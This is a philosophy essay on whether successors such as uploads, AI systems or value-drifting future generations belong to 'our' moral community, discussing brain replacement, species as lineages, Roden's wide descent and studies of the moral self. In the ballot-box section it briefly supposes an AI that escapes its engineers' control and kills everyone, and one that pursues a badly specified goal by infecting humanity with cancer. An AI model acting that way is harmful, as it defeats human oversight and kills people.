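Instantaneous replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed. A machine that replaced 10,000 neurons every second would replace a whole brain in 100 days, and one that replaced a million every second would finish in one day. If slow replacement preserves the patient and instantaneous replacement does not, the outcome must change somewhere between those speeds. A sharp cut-off at some particular speed looks arbitrary, while a smooth transition would mean that physically identical brains contained different proportions of the old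 person and a new one. Wiley and Koene think it simpler to suppose that neither distance nor speed matters, in which case either all three procedures preserve the person or none does.

Wiley and Koene expect the objection that this is a sorites argument. They reply that in a real sorites, everyone agrees that the two ends differ, and the puzzle is where the difference arises. With uploading, people disagree about whether the ends differ at all. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a conclusion just because small steps lead to it. A believer in inheritance could borrow it, since nobody has shown that cohort 100 is not us, but it is less useful there. Wiley and Koene compare physically identical brains, so they can reasonably ask what could make one the original person and the other not. Cohorts 0 and 100 differ in what their members are made of and in what they value, and either difference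 might matter.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the popular view that the speed of replacement can matter. He notes that "there is no relevant difference between *x* and *y*" is not a transitive relation, because several irrelevant differences can add up to a relevant one. His main reply is that most people, and most metaphysicians, accept that ordinary objects can survive gradual replacement of their parts but not sudden and complete replacement. If a garage replaces a worn part, you get your own car back, but if the mechanics throw away every part and build the same model from new ones overnight, you get a new car.

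To explain why, Weber uses the idea of immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones, as distinct from one object acting on another. A new part does not at first belong to the thing's own causal history, but it becomes an old part after working alongside the old parts for a while. The level of immanent causation depends on how much of the next state the old parts cause.

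Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 equal parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit, three parts are still new after ten units, so the level of immanent causation is 97%. At five parts per unit it is 85%, and at ten it is 70%. In general, once the process is under way, each additional part replaced per unit lowers the level by three percentage points, up to 33 parts per unit. If all the parts are replaced at once, the level is zero.

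On this account, gradual uploading slowly turns one brain from living tissue into silicon, whereas instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy destroy one brain and supply another. If people survive only as long as their brains do, they can survive only the gradual procedure. Philosophers disagree about whether survival requires keeping the same brain. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, which destroys the brain and builds a duplicate elsewhere, and 31% thought they would die.

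Weber has a good answer to the claim that the rate of replacement can't matter. His account is weaker on how long an artificial neuron must work before it counts as an old part of the brain, because the three units in his model are only an assumption. He also accepts that, as immanent causation decreases, there must be either a sharp cut-off or a range of borderline cases of survival. He doesn't think this is a particular problem for his view, since most natural kinds of thing have borderline cases.

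Communities have something like immanent causation too. Suppose a few newcomers settle in a village every year, learn its customs from the people already there and later teach them to others. After a century none of the original villagers is alive, but it is natural to say that the village has survived. If a landlord evicted everybody one night and moved in strangers, the old houses would hold a new community. In the chain, each cohort raises the next, so a good deal of what cohort 100 is like comes from cohort 0. This is a better reason to believe in inheritance than the smallness of the steps, because it identifies something that the cohorts pass on. But it only supports the claim that one community lasts from cohort 0 to cohort 100, and leaves open whether "us" refers to that community for as long as it lasts, whatever its members become.

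### From persons to groups

Dave's argument also has a logical advantage over the inheritance argument. If each Dave is identical to the next, the first is identical to the last, because identity is transitive. But cohorts 37 and 38 are not identical, since they have different members and live at the same time. They are supposed to be linked by membership of the same community, so a believer in inheritance needs a rule by which membership passes from one cohort to the next, and the logic of identity doesn't provide one.

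Membership is not transitive. A singer may belong to a choir, and the choir to a national federation, without the singer belonging to the federation. Sharing a community is not transitive either. A woman may share a village with her cousin and a city with her colleague, while the cousin and the colleague have no community in common. If we hold one group fixed, "belongs to the same group as" is transitive, but we can apply it only after deciding who belongs to that group.

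Identity is also one-to-one, which causes trouble for uploading. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines copying the information in a person's brain to two computers at once. Each resulting person has an equally good claim to be the original, but they can't both be her, because they would then be identical to each other. Membership in a group isn't one-to-one, so both uploads and many more copies could be villagers.

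A group relativist can therefore leave open whether an upload is the same person as the human it came from. Children become villagers without being identical to any earlier villager, and a man who emigrates may stop being a villager while remaining the same man. Personal survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for group membership, so even if Chalmers or Weber were entirely right about survival, a relativist would still not know whose standards count.

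A whole community can branch as well. Suppose the chain divides after cohort 30, and one line keeps rule N while the other abandons it. Both lines are continuous with cohort 0, but they can't both be identical to the original community, since they are not identical to each other. Yet if continuity is enough for membership, both lines are us, and "our" standards both forbid and permit replacing humans. A relativist could avoid this result by adding a condition that selects one line or neither, but the chain of small steps would not supply it.

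We also accept more readily for groups than for persons that a question about survival has no answer. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) asks whether England was the same nation after 1066 as before. He discusses a view, which comes from Parfit, that a nation's survival consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics. On this view, if these hold only to a moderate degree, there may be no definite answer, and any decision we make will be partly arbitrary.

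Few people find that disturbing about England, but it is hard to believe about oneself. If someone will be in agony tomorrow, it seems that this person must either be me or not be me. Weber suggests that we have this intuition because we imagine our own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience. We don't imagine a nation's future that way. Chalmers's strongest point for his first premise, that one neuron can hardly make the difference between life and death, is therefore much weaker for groups. If membership ended between cohorts 61 and 62, the boundary might be arbitrary, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had died.

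A group can outlive all its members, which makes "us" ambiguous in a way that the inheritance argument obscures. Suppose miners founded a choir in 1900. The mine has since closed, and nurses and accountants now sing film music in the same hall. It is still the same choir, and the nurses are full members. But if a founder had asked whether its future singers would be "us", the answer would have depended on whether he meant the choir or the miners of the valley, even though an unbroken series of rehearsals connects him to the nurses in both cases.

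Present humans could think of "us" as a community that includes whoever its members raise, in which case cohort 100 has a good claim to belong. They could also think of "us" as beings with a certain kind of body or outlook, and then our community may have ended long before cohort 100, even if every cohort welcomed the next.

The unbroken chain is still a real relation, and not every possible successor would have it. Cohort 100 shares a history with us, which a population of machines on a distant planet would not, even if it happened to have exactly the same bodies and opinions as cohort 100. But to conclude that this history makes cohort 100 part of "us", we need the further claim that continuity is enough for membership even after every close resemblance has gone. A believer in inheritance has to argue for that claim separately, because dividing the same change into a thousand steps instead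 of a hundred would give us no more reason to accept it.

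## Is descent from humans enough to belong?

Clans, nations and some religions count people as members because of their ancestry. Someone who thinks membership is inherited can likewise argue that our successors belong with us because they come from us, whatever their bodies and values. This would supply the missing claim that continuity is enough for membership. The best-developed model for this view comes from biology, where many people think that an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestry, and that its features are only evidence of this.

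### Species as lineages

Belonging to a species seems to depend on origin, whereas an atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it came from. *What Is an Individual* imagines humanoids on a distant planet who are biologically identical to us, as in *Star Trek*, and concludes that they would not be *Homo sapiens*, because a species exists only in one place and one period.

Biologists traditionally treated a species as a class, which anything with the right traits could join at any time or place. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that species can play their part in evolution only if they are individuals, meaning historical entities with their own location and dates. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, explains that on this view a tiger is part of its species much as a cell is part of the tiger, and the parts can differ from one another. No list of traits could define the species,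 because tigers vary and evolution could change any trait on the list. An individual, by contrast, can change a great deal and still be the same individual.

If "we" are a lineage in this sense, cohort 100 could have artificial brains and have lost rule N and still belong. But the biology gives this view less support than it seems to. Brigandt complains that defenders of Hull's view stress how much a species can change but never say what keeps it the same species. Dupré, in *What Species Are Individuals?*, adds that a lineage counts as an individual only if it has enough integration and coherence, and that sexual reproduction is the most plausible source of these. Uploads copied from other uploads would need to get their integration and coherence some other way.

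Biologists also have to decide when one species ends and another begins. Palaeontologists sometimes divide a single unbroken line into successive species because the late forms look so unlike the early ones. They call the end of the earlier species a pseudoextinction, since all its members are dead but their descendants live on under another name. The point where the name changes can be fairly arbitrary.

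Phylogenetic systematics, now the prevailing approach to classification, has a stricter convention. According to Brigandt, new groups arise only when a lineage splits, not when it changes without splitting. On the orthodox version, a species that splits in two ceases to exist and two new species begin.

If we apply this convention to the chain and count raising a successor as reproduction, cohort 100 belongs to the same species as cohort 0 as long as the line never splits, even though cohort 100 has no living tissue. But if a few thousand members of cohort 5 move to an island, refuse further implants and never mix with the others again, the line splits and the original species ends. Cohort 100 and the islanders then belong to two new species, although the islanders have hardly changed and nobody on the mainland has done anything differently. It is hard to believe that cohort 100's claim to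 be one of us depends on whether some other people once moved to an island, though the convention may be useful for drawing family trees.

It is also unclear whether raising or building a successor counts as reproduction. Scientists who hope to bring back the woolly mammoth face a similar question. According to Brigandt, if belonging to a species is a matter of similarity, an animal that is similar enough to a mammoth is a mammoth. If it requires an unbroken lineage, the answer depends on whether a laboratory technique such as putting an old cell nucleus into a new egg counts as reproduction, which philosophers have not settled. The same question arises for an upload made from a scan of a dead person's brain.

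Biology doesn't offer a single definition of "species" either. Brigandt cites counts of 22 and 28 species concepts in use, and notes that people may legitimately choose among them for practical reasons. The Alabama sturgeon, for example, is a critically endangered species under one concept but part of a larger, unthreatened species under another. A group relativist who asks biologists who "we" are will therefore get several answers and need some further reason for picking one.

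### From a Somali beach to the chimpanzees

In *Gaps in the Mind*, Dawkins (1993) imagines a woman on the coast of southern Somalia holding her mother's hand. Her mother holds the grandmother's hand, and so on inland, with one yard for each person. Dawkins puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees between five and seven million years ago, or about half a million generations, so she stands less than 300 miles from the coast. The conversion is correct (500,000 yards is 284 miles, or 457 kilometres), but that many generations would mean that mothers were on average only 10 to 14 years older than their daughters. At 25 years per generation, the line would contain 200,000 to 280,000 women and be 114 to 159 miles long.

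With her other hand, the ancestor holds a second daughter, from whom chimpanzees descend. This daughter's descendants form a second line back to the coast, facing the first. Sister faces sister, then cousin faces cousin, until the living woman faces a living chimpanzee. Someone who walked up one line and down the other would find no sharp break, because each mother looks about as much like her daughter as mothers usually do.

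There was therefore no obvious first human born to a non-human mother. Dawkins tells of a lawyer who thought the theory of evolution had a fatal flaw. The lawyer reasoned that if species A turns into species B, at some point a mother of species A must have a child of species B. Members of different species can't interbreed, the lawyer argued, yet a child could hardly be so different from its parents that it couldn't breed with their kind. Dawkins replies that people impose the division into species, and that an animal can be halfway between two species, or a tenth of the way from one to the other.

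Our line of descent became human without an obvious first human, and it could stop being human in the same way. So even if there was no first human, it doesn't follow that humanity will last as long as the line does. We can't tell from facts about parents and children whether the line will stay human.

The doubled line also counts against the idea that descent is enough. Suppose the ancestor in the middle could have wondered which later creatures would be "us". The woman and the chimpanzee on the beach both descend from her, so if descent were enough, both would belong to her community, even though the chimpanzee knows no moral rules. A defender of descent can answer that the ancestor probably had no moral standards to pass on. But that answer makes belonging depend on inheriting moral standards as well as on descent.

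Dawkins concludes that it should make no moral difference that the intermediates are dead. He thinks the discovery of a single living *Australopithecus*, a relative of ours thought to be extinct, would throw our laws and ethics into confusion. In the chain, cohort 0 likewise dies out long before cohort 100 appears, which may make cohort 100 seem more foreign to us than it would if all 101 cohorts lived side by side.

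He also thinks we need better reasons than cousinship for treating some creatures better than others, since octopuses could easily have evolved brains and feelings to rival ours. This is a good argument about which creatures to protect, but it doesn't settle whether descent matters for setting standards.

### Roden's wide descent

The philosopher David Roden gives a detailed account of descent that covers successors without biological parents. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) starts from the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human because of a history of technical alteration. "Descendants" can't mean only biological offspring here, because that would leave out uploads and AI. Roden also thinks that technology has shaped humans all along. For example, dairy farming seems to have favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so early herders altered their descendants'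 bodies without meaning to.

He distinguishes two senses of "human". Narrow humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is a network of these people and their languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals. A thing is a wide human for as long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to it. A farmer is human in both senses, while her pig, phone and toothbrush are human only in the wide sense.

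Roden then defines wide descent recursively, which means that he picks out a first generation and gives a rule for adding later ones. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process and either of these holds:

1. A part of the Wide Human caused the process, whether that part was living, technological or a mixture.
2. A wide human descendant caused the process.

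If engineers build an AI system, the first clause makes it a wide descendant. If that system designs another, which designs a third, the second clause covers them both, and it would apply just as fully after a million more generations.

A wide descendant need not be a wide human. A robot that relies on people for electricity and repairs is a wide human. If its successors mine their own metal, run their own power stations and build their own offspring, they have left the network and gone "feral", in Roden's word. Under his disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human through technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of a being that has. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) restricts this to agents, so a shipwreck or a discarded phone doesn't become posthuman merely because people have stopped using it.

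| Example | Part of the Wide Human? | Wide descendant? | Posthuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toothbrush in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| A discarded phone | No | Yes | No |
| An upload who works in a human firm and relies on its computers | Yes | Yes | No |
| A self-sufficient colony of AI systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoids who evolved on another planet | No | No | No |

Roden's thesis doesn't require an essential human property, such as rationality, that posthumans would lack, though most people would expect that to be the difference. He doesn't deny that such a property could exist, but he argues that essences play no part in our best scientific explanations. He also rejects Nicholas Agar's proposal that posthumans would arise when enhanced people could no longer breed with the rest. Barriers to breeding would matter much less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, or if minds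 reproduced by copying.

### Is disconnection a sharper line?

An advantage of disconnection over a lost essence is that we can look for evidence of it, by finding out who repairs the machines and who supplies the power. A sudden disconnection would also be easy to date, for instance if a thousand uploads left for an asteroid with their own factory and never made contact again.

A slow disconnection would have no sharp boundary. A town of uploads that buys all its computer parts from humans might learn to make half of them itself, then 90%, then 99%, and no percentage would mark the start of its independence. Roden accepts that disconnection could happen by degrees, over periods longer than a lifetime, and that it could remain partial. For example, beings who no longer thought in anything like sentences might keep some ability to talk to us.

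His two essays also suggest different places to draw the line. In 2013 he describes the capacity to function outside the network, and in 2018 a being that now acts outside it. A town that could make all its own parts but still buys some from old friends has the capacity without using it, so it fits only the 2013 description.

The chain raises a harder problem, because the network itself may not survive to the end of it. Cohort 100 learns its language from cohort 99, lives among institutions that go back to cohort 0 and has never left the network, but the network no longer contains any biological humans. Roden compares biological humans to vital organs of present technical systems, which suggests that the Wide Human would end with them. Yet he also says that the Wide Human is a complex individual, as a species is, and individuals can survive the replacement of their parts. Cohort 100 belongs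 to the Wide Human as fully as we do if the Wide Human has survived, and is outside it otherwise. To decide whether the last cohort is still us, we therefore have to decide whether the network is still the same network.

Roden conceded in 2018 that the thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". Restricting it to agents doesn't help, because he doubts that any theory of agency could cover all agents. His minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, but he also imagines "hyperplastic" beings, which could alter their own structure as finely as they liked and which we might be unable to recognise as agents.

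Roden can accept a vague boundary because he wants to leave room for posthumans whose nature nobody can predict. But a group relativist has to know whose standards to consult, and for that purpose disconnection is about as vague as the membership it was supposed to clarify.

### Ballot boxes and mind children

Even if Roden's line were sharp, it would be in the wrong place for a relativist, because it doesn't depend on moral opinions. The uploads on the asteroid might keep all of our moral opinions and still be posthuman. An AI system that despised us would be a wide human for as long as it needed our power stations and did some work in return.

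Wide descent also includes too much. A toothbrush has no moral opinions to count, but a chatbot produces them on demand. In the village where 52 people condemn care homes and 48 accept them, suppose a care-home company installs five chatbots that it has trained to praise care homes. They are wide descendants of humans. If descent were enough to give them a say, the village would now permit care homes by 53 to 52, and the company would have changed what is right there by installing chatbots. This is more like stuffing a ballot box than like members changing their minds, which a relativist has to accept as a way for standards to change.

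A hostile AI that escapes its engineers' control and kills everyone is as much a wide descendant as a benevolent upload. If descent were enough to belong, the victims' community would continue in their killer, and the killer's approval would help settle whether the killing was wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that such a system might, depending on its characteristics, be a reasonably satisfactory successor. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* finds this unlikely in the standard scenarios, where a powerful tool, typically without consciousness, pursues a goal its makers specified badly. For example, it might infect all of humanity with cancer to find a cure sooner. Makers who designed it only to be useful would have had little reason to give it the qualities we would want in a successor.

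These cases don't refute Roden, because he offers wide descent as a neutral description of where successors might come from and attaches no rights to it. Some writers mean more than this when they call AI systems our descendants. Moravec's "mind children" inherit human knowledge and culture instead of genes. Minsky argued in a 1994 article that robots would inherit the Earth as our children. Robin Hanson also regards AI systems as descendants, since they grow out of our culture and economy, and he points out that our biological descendants may come to have values just as strange to us.

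This is partly right. Most of what makes a child a villager, including her language, her manners and her sense of what people owe their parents, doesn't come from her genes, and an AI system that learns from human writing picks up much of the same. Hanson's comparison also shows that anyone who would welcome biological descendants however much their values changed can't consistently reject artificial ones merely because their values might change too.

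But even among humans, biological descent isn't enough to give someone a say in a group's standards. If some villagers emigrated to Australia a century ago, nobody would poll their great-grandchildren to find out what the village thinks of care homes. The village's own infants don't help set its standards either. So calling AI systems our children gives them at most the position of children, who don't have a say by birth but may acquire one later.

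### What descent would need beside it

The best reply in defense of lineage is that descent is necessary for membership but not sufficient. The company's chatbots, the hostile AI and the Australian great-grandchildren would then be excluded because they lack something else that membership requires. Perfect strangers would be excluded because they aren't descended from us, however much they resemble us.

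To test whether descent is necessary, we can imagine that someone leaves a baby from the planet of humanoids on a doorstep in the village. She has no human ancestors, and no human made her. If the villagers bring her up, she will be as much a villager as the children next door. So the reply works only if "descent" covers the villagers' part in making her who she is, through her upbringing, as well as anyone's part in making her exist. An adult immigrant who learns the local customs from her neighbours also meets this condition. In this broad sense, descent is plausibly necessary for belonging to a community that lasts for generations.

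On the further ingredient, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* would put the most trust in successors that were conscious and had inherited our better qualities. It compares existence without consciousness to sleepwalking through extra years of life, which few people would choose even if they wrote a great novel while sleepwalking. This comparison concerns whether the successors' lives would have value. It is less clear that only conscious beings could help set a community's standards.

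According to a review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, a being can be an agent, in that it acts independently, without being a moral agent. The reviewer thinks Roden focuses too much on reflection and deliberation and neglects moral motivation and emotion. If posthumans were strange enough, it might be impossible to include them in a human moral community.

Dupré's requirement of integration suggests another possible test of belonging. A village is integrated because its members bring each other up, argue, hold each other responsible and sometimes give way. The company's chatbots would fail this test if nothing the neighbours told them could change their praise of care homes. An AI system that had lived in the village for thirty years, and had changed its mind and other people's, might pass.

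Integration is a better criterion than bare descent, but it mainly connects contemporaries. Brigandt mentions an oddity of defining species by interbreeding. Each population may be able to breed with the next one along, while populations on opposite sides of the globe cannot breed with each other. Similarly, each cohort is thoroughly integrated with its neighbours, but nobody in cohort 0 ever argues with anybody in cohort 100. If cohort 100's community is still ours, it must be because of what the cohorts hand down. Many people would expect that to include shared values, but in the main chain nobody supports rule N from cohort 90 onwards.

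## Must successors share our standards or feel part of the same people?

A successor could have human ancestors and a human upbringing and still care about nothing that we care about. In "Obligations to Future Generations" (1972), the philosopher Martin Golding argued that what we owe to people who will live long after us depends on whether they will share our ideals. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, summarises the argument as the claim that we have obligations to future people because, and to the extent that, they are members of our moral community.

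Golding says people can form such a community by making an explicit contract, which sets out what they owe each other, or by living under an arrangement in which everyone benefits from everyone else's efforts. Neither can connect us with people born 500 years from now, who can't make a contract with us or do anything for us. The only remaining basis is a social ideal, a conception of the good life for human beings. If we hold such an ideal, and a life of that kind would also be good for future people, we have something to promote on their behalf.

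Golding infers that our obligations probably don't extend very far into the future. The more distant a generation is, the less we know about how its members will live and whether they will still want what we call a good life, so the less likely it is that we have an obligation to promote their good. For example, a couple might plant an orchard for their descendants. Their grandchildren will probably enjoy the apples, but if their descendants in 500 years are uploads, nobody will eat them, and the couple don't know what those descendants would want instead.

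Golding's moral community consists of the beings we have obligations to, whereas a group relativist mainly needs to know who helps set the standards. The relativist can still borrow Golding's test and say that successors help set our standards only if they share our social ideal.

### An odd form of relativism?

Hubin complains in a footnote that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism", but does not explain why. Relativists usually say that what we owe people depends on our standards, and he may object that Golding's account makes it depend on theirs as well. Two generations could then face the same danger from our waste dump but have different claims on us, because only one shares our idea of a good life. We could also reduce our obligations by raising our children not to share it.

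Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, reports that critics in the 1970s similarly thought appeals to a moral community excluded too many people. She cites Brian Barry, who took such views to mean that we have obligations to future people only if we expect them to live in ways that would make us regard them as members of our moral community.

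The charge is fair if shared ideals are the only source of obligations. It is much weaker against the claim that we needn't promote people's good when we can't tell what it is. The couple don't wrong the uploads by failing to guess what they would like. The waste dump case requires little guessing, since hardly any living person would want poisoned groundwater, whatever their other ideals.

Hubin's own theory also makes our duties depend on attitudes. He adapts John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Hubin supposes they know that parents generally treat their children's well-being as part of their own. They would therefore agree to save something for the next generation, in case they turn out to be parents. But Hubin accepts that without this concern, people would have no duty of justice regarding the next generation.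 His theory thus bases duties on whom we love, and it isn't obvious that this is less arbitrary than basing them on what successors value, as Golding does.

Hubin also considers whether people's concern for their children might extend to later generations, since their children will care about their own children, and so on. This would link cohort 0 to cohort 100 in the chain, but the link could be very weak. If each step preserved 90% of the concern, cohort 0 would care about cohort 10 only 35% as much as about itself (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and about cohort 100 less than 0.003% as much.

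Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, examines a principled version of this decline, which he calls discounting for kinship: people may be partial to the generations closest to them. Kinship would fade at the same rate in every version of the chain, whether or not values changed. Golding's test can give a different result when only bodies change, because cohort 100 then supports rule N, the rule against replacing humans, as strongly as we do.

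### Communities that outlast their members

In *Why Posterity Matters*, De-Shalit calls Golding perhaps the first scholar to discuss community in connection with justice between generations, but doubts that Golding really thought of future people as members of our community. De-Shalit thinks they are. He argues that if we accept that a community is part of who we are and that we owe something to its other members, we should accept the same about members who are not yet born.

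One objection is that people who never meet can't form a community. Norman Care, whom De-Shalit discusses, argues that present and future people can't reciprocate and so can't develop the necessary loyalty. De-Shalit answers that people already behave as if their communities span generations. They baptise their children, open parliaments with old ceremonies and mourn soldiers who died before the mourners were born. Many also feel guilty about the environmental damage they will leave behind. He admits that such behaviour may reflect only subjective feelings. People can also feel guilty about harming strangers, so guilt is weak evidence of a shared community.

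De-Shalit's community depends on moral similarity, so it fades as the values of later generations diverge from ours. Our "positive" obligations, such as leaving them useful resources, fade with it. But we keep a strong "negative" obligation not to cause people enormous harm or death, however remote they are. De-Shalit doesn't derive this obligation from community, but compares it with the feeling of many Westerners that they should help starving people in Somalia. People in the distant future therefore keep their claim against our waste dump even if they disagree with us, which avoids the worst consequence of Golding's account.

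De-Shalit also insists that members must be free to examine their community's values, and to try to change them or leave. This fits awkwardly with the idea that the community fades as values diverge. Suppose every generation discusses its values carefully and revises them a little. Each generation acts as good members should, yet after enough revisions the latest may no longer belong to the same community as the earliest. De-Shalit could accept this, but then he can't treat diverging values as a sign that somebody stopped being a good member.

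The philosopher Janna Thompson relies less on agreement. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, reproduces long extracts from her argument. She starts from "lifetime-transcending interests", which concern what happens before we are born or may happen after we die, such as how our grandchildren will fare or what will become of our reputation. She thinks these interests are an important part of a meaningful life, so members of a community have reason to maintain practices in which each generation makes demands on its successors and honours the legitimate demands of its predecessors.

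One of Thompson's examples is Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian who wants a Christian burial with her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who thinks bodies should be cremated after doctors take any usable organs for transplants. Thompson argues that the atheist has reason to give Mabel her burial, because the atheist also wants survivors to respect a request, in this case to donate organs. A common practice binds the two, although they disagree completely about funerals.

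Thompson (1999), in *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity*, notes that people who feel special obligations to a community often claim duties to its past members too. David Miller, for example, describes members of a nation as inheriting an obligation to continue the work of forebears who toiled and shed blood for it. People can inherit an obligation without sharing the opinions of those they owe it to, so a community based on inheritance can survive considerable changes in its values.

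Cohort 0 might try to use this practice to protect rule N. On Thompson's account, the dead can demand that we don't spread malicious lies about them, but this is different from demanding that we adopt their ideals or continue their projects. Cohort 0 therefore couldn't oblige cohort 60 to believe in rule N, but it could perhaps ask cohort 60 to follow the rule without believing in it, as Mabel's relative follows her wishes.

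Thompson's discussion of old buildings partly supports that request. If a city council demolishes historic buildings because most people now prefer shopping malls, the next generation loses the chance to value those buildings. Similarly, if cohort 60 allowed humans to disappear, nobody afterwards could choose to continue a human way of life. But rule N would restrict what every later generation could do with its own bodies and children, which is a far greater demand than a request for one funeral. Thompson requires us to honour only legitimate demands, and a relativist would still have to ask whose standards make a demand legitimate.

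Even Thompson's community needs some agreement, because the good its generations share is the practice of making and fulfilling such demands. A later generation that regarded every wish of the dead as meaningless would have abandoned the practice that is supposed to unite it with earlier ones.

### Unanimous by definition

For a relativist, it matters a great deal whether membership depends on agreement. This is easiest to see in the variant of the chain where only values change. Suppose each cohort contains 100 people. The table compares what happens if membership requires accepting rule N with what happens if it requires only being raised in the community.

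| Cohort | Members, if they must accept N | Support for N among them | Members, if upbringing is enough | Support for N among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% | 100 | 90% |
| 40 | 50 | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 10 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 90 | 0 | No members left | 100 | 0% |

If members must accept rule N, the community can never reject it, because anyone who rejects it stops being a member. "Replacing humans is wrong" therefore stays true relative to us for as long as any members remain, even as the community shrinks until nobody belongs to it. The agreement comes from the membership condition, whatever the merits of the rule, just as a chess club that expels everyone who loses interest in chess will always agree that chess is worth playing.

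The definition is also circular. To find out what a group's standards are, we need to know who belongs to it, but if members are the people who share its standards, we need to know the standards first. Let S(M) be the standards of a group M, and let A(s) be all the people who accept standards s. The definition then requires that

> M = A(S(M)).

In cohort 0, the 90 people who accept rule N meet this condition. So do the 10 who reject it, because their group permits replacing humans and contains exactly the people who agree with this. Each group is "us" by its own standards, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

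The relativist could start with everyone in cohort 0 and say that the majority's standards are ours. But this identifies the original group by something other than agreement, such as being a human alive today. The 10 dissenters would also have helped set the standards that then exclude them.

If upbringing is enough for membership, the definition is not circular, but drift can reverse the verdict. Once most members reject rule N, the community's standards permit replacing humans, even though nobody has left the community or made a mistake by its current standards. This may alarm people in cohort 0 who hoped that "our" standards would always protect humanity, but a relativist needs to allow such changes. If people had to accept a community's standards to belong to it, the first opponents of slavery would have left their societies as soon as they objected, and no society could ever have come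 to condemn slavery.

A compromise is to require agreement on most standards. Suppose cohort 0 has ten core standards, including rule N, and a member must accept at least seven. A woman who rejects only rule N still belongs, so if everyone comes to agree with her, the community's verdict changes. If she rejects four standards, she no longer belongs. Golding's test is probably closer to this, since two people can share a conception of the good life while disagreeing about a particular rule.

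This allows some drift, but the relativist must still explain why seven standards are enough and why the list should stay as cohort 0 wrote it. If we instead compared each cohort with the one before it, the community could replace all ten standards one at a time without anyone ceasing to belong. Later cohorts would then be continuous with cohort 0 without closely resembling it, as in Parfit's example of people who reproduce by dividing.

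### When is Jim still Jim?

A relativist could ask whom people recognise as one of their own instead of listing standards that successors must share. Psychologists have studied related judgments, mostly about individuals. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which changes make someone seem like a different person.

In the first experiment, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has a car accident in 2049. Doctors replace the damaged parts of his brain with stored brain tissue. Each participant read one of five versions of what happened next and rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

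| Jim after the operation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Thinks and acts as before | 2.3 |
| Can't recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Has lost his memories | 3.7 |
| Has lost all his desires | 3.7 |
| Has lost his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral midpoint of 4, and not by much. When people explained their answers, 61% of those who had read about the loss of conscience said that morality gives a person his identity, while none of those who had read that Jim's mind was unchanged said that brain tissue does.

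The other experiments gave similar results. In one, 209 people rated how much a person would be changed by a pill that removed a single trait. The average rating was 61% for losing a moral trait and 39% for losing a memory. This gap is a large effect, about 1.1 times the standard deviation of participants' individual gaps (calculated from the published test statistic). Another 318 people judged which traits a soul would take into a new body, and 118 judged which would survive reincarnation. Both groups put moral traits first.

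The fifth experiment is the closest to value drift because it concerned changes over a long time. Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after 40 years and to rate, from 0 to 100, how much different changes would alter the friend's true self. Moral changes scored 62, personality changes 45 and memory changes 36. The highest-rated single change was becoming racist, at 74. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025, which also compared morality with ideology and religion.

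These findings suggest that people might find cohort 100 more familiar if only its bodies had changed than if only its values had. But Jim's doctors replaced only the damaged parts of his brain, and they used living tissue, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a mind uploaded to a computer.

Losing one's conscience is also different from rejecting rule N. Members of cohort 100 might be honest, kind and scrupulous but think there is nothing wrong with replacing humans. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected a change in a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, to affect identity more than a change in a controversial one, such as one about abortion. If this also holds for rule N, someone who comes to reject it in cohort 0, where 90% accept it, may seem to have become a different person. In cohort 40, where opinion is evenly divided,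 people may hardly notice the same change, so drift would become less conspicuous as it went on.

*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports an objection by Starmans and Bloom (2018) that studies like these confuse identity with similarity. We might say a reformed thief is "not the same man" but still expect him to repay what he stole. A participant who gives Jim a 5 may mean only that Jim has changed a lot.

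### Feeling part of the same people

Groups need separate evidence because they can survive a complete change of members. In *Perceived collective continuity*, Sani, Bowe and colleagues (2007) ran two studies in two countries on how people see their own groups as lasting through time. They found that this perception has two distinct elements, cultural continuity (the sense that the group hands down its norms and traditions) and historical continuity (the sense that the events of its past are connected).

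In the chain where only values change, people in cohort 100 might feel a strong historical continuity with us because they know exactly how each cohort led to the next, yet think that hardly any of our norms had survived. A relativist would have to decide how much that feeling of continuity matters compared with shared norms.

People who see their group as continuous over time tend to identify with it more strongly. *Perceiving collective continuity* (Sani, 2008) measured both in 200 students at the University of Dundee. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived continuity scored, on average, 0.43 standard deviations higher on identification with the group. The figure was almost the same, 0.42, among 180 members of the public. These surveys don't establish which causes which, since people who already love their country may be more likely to see its history as continuous.

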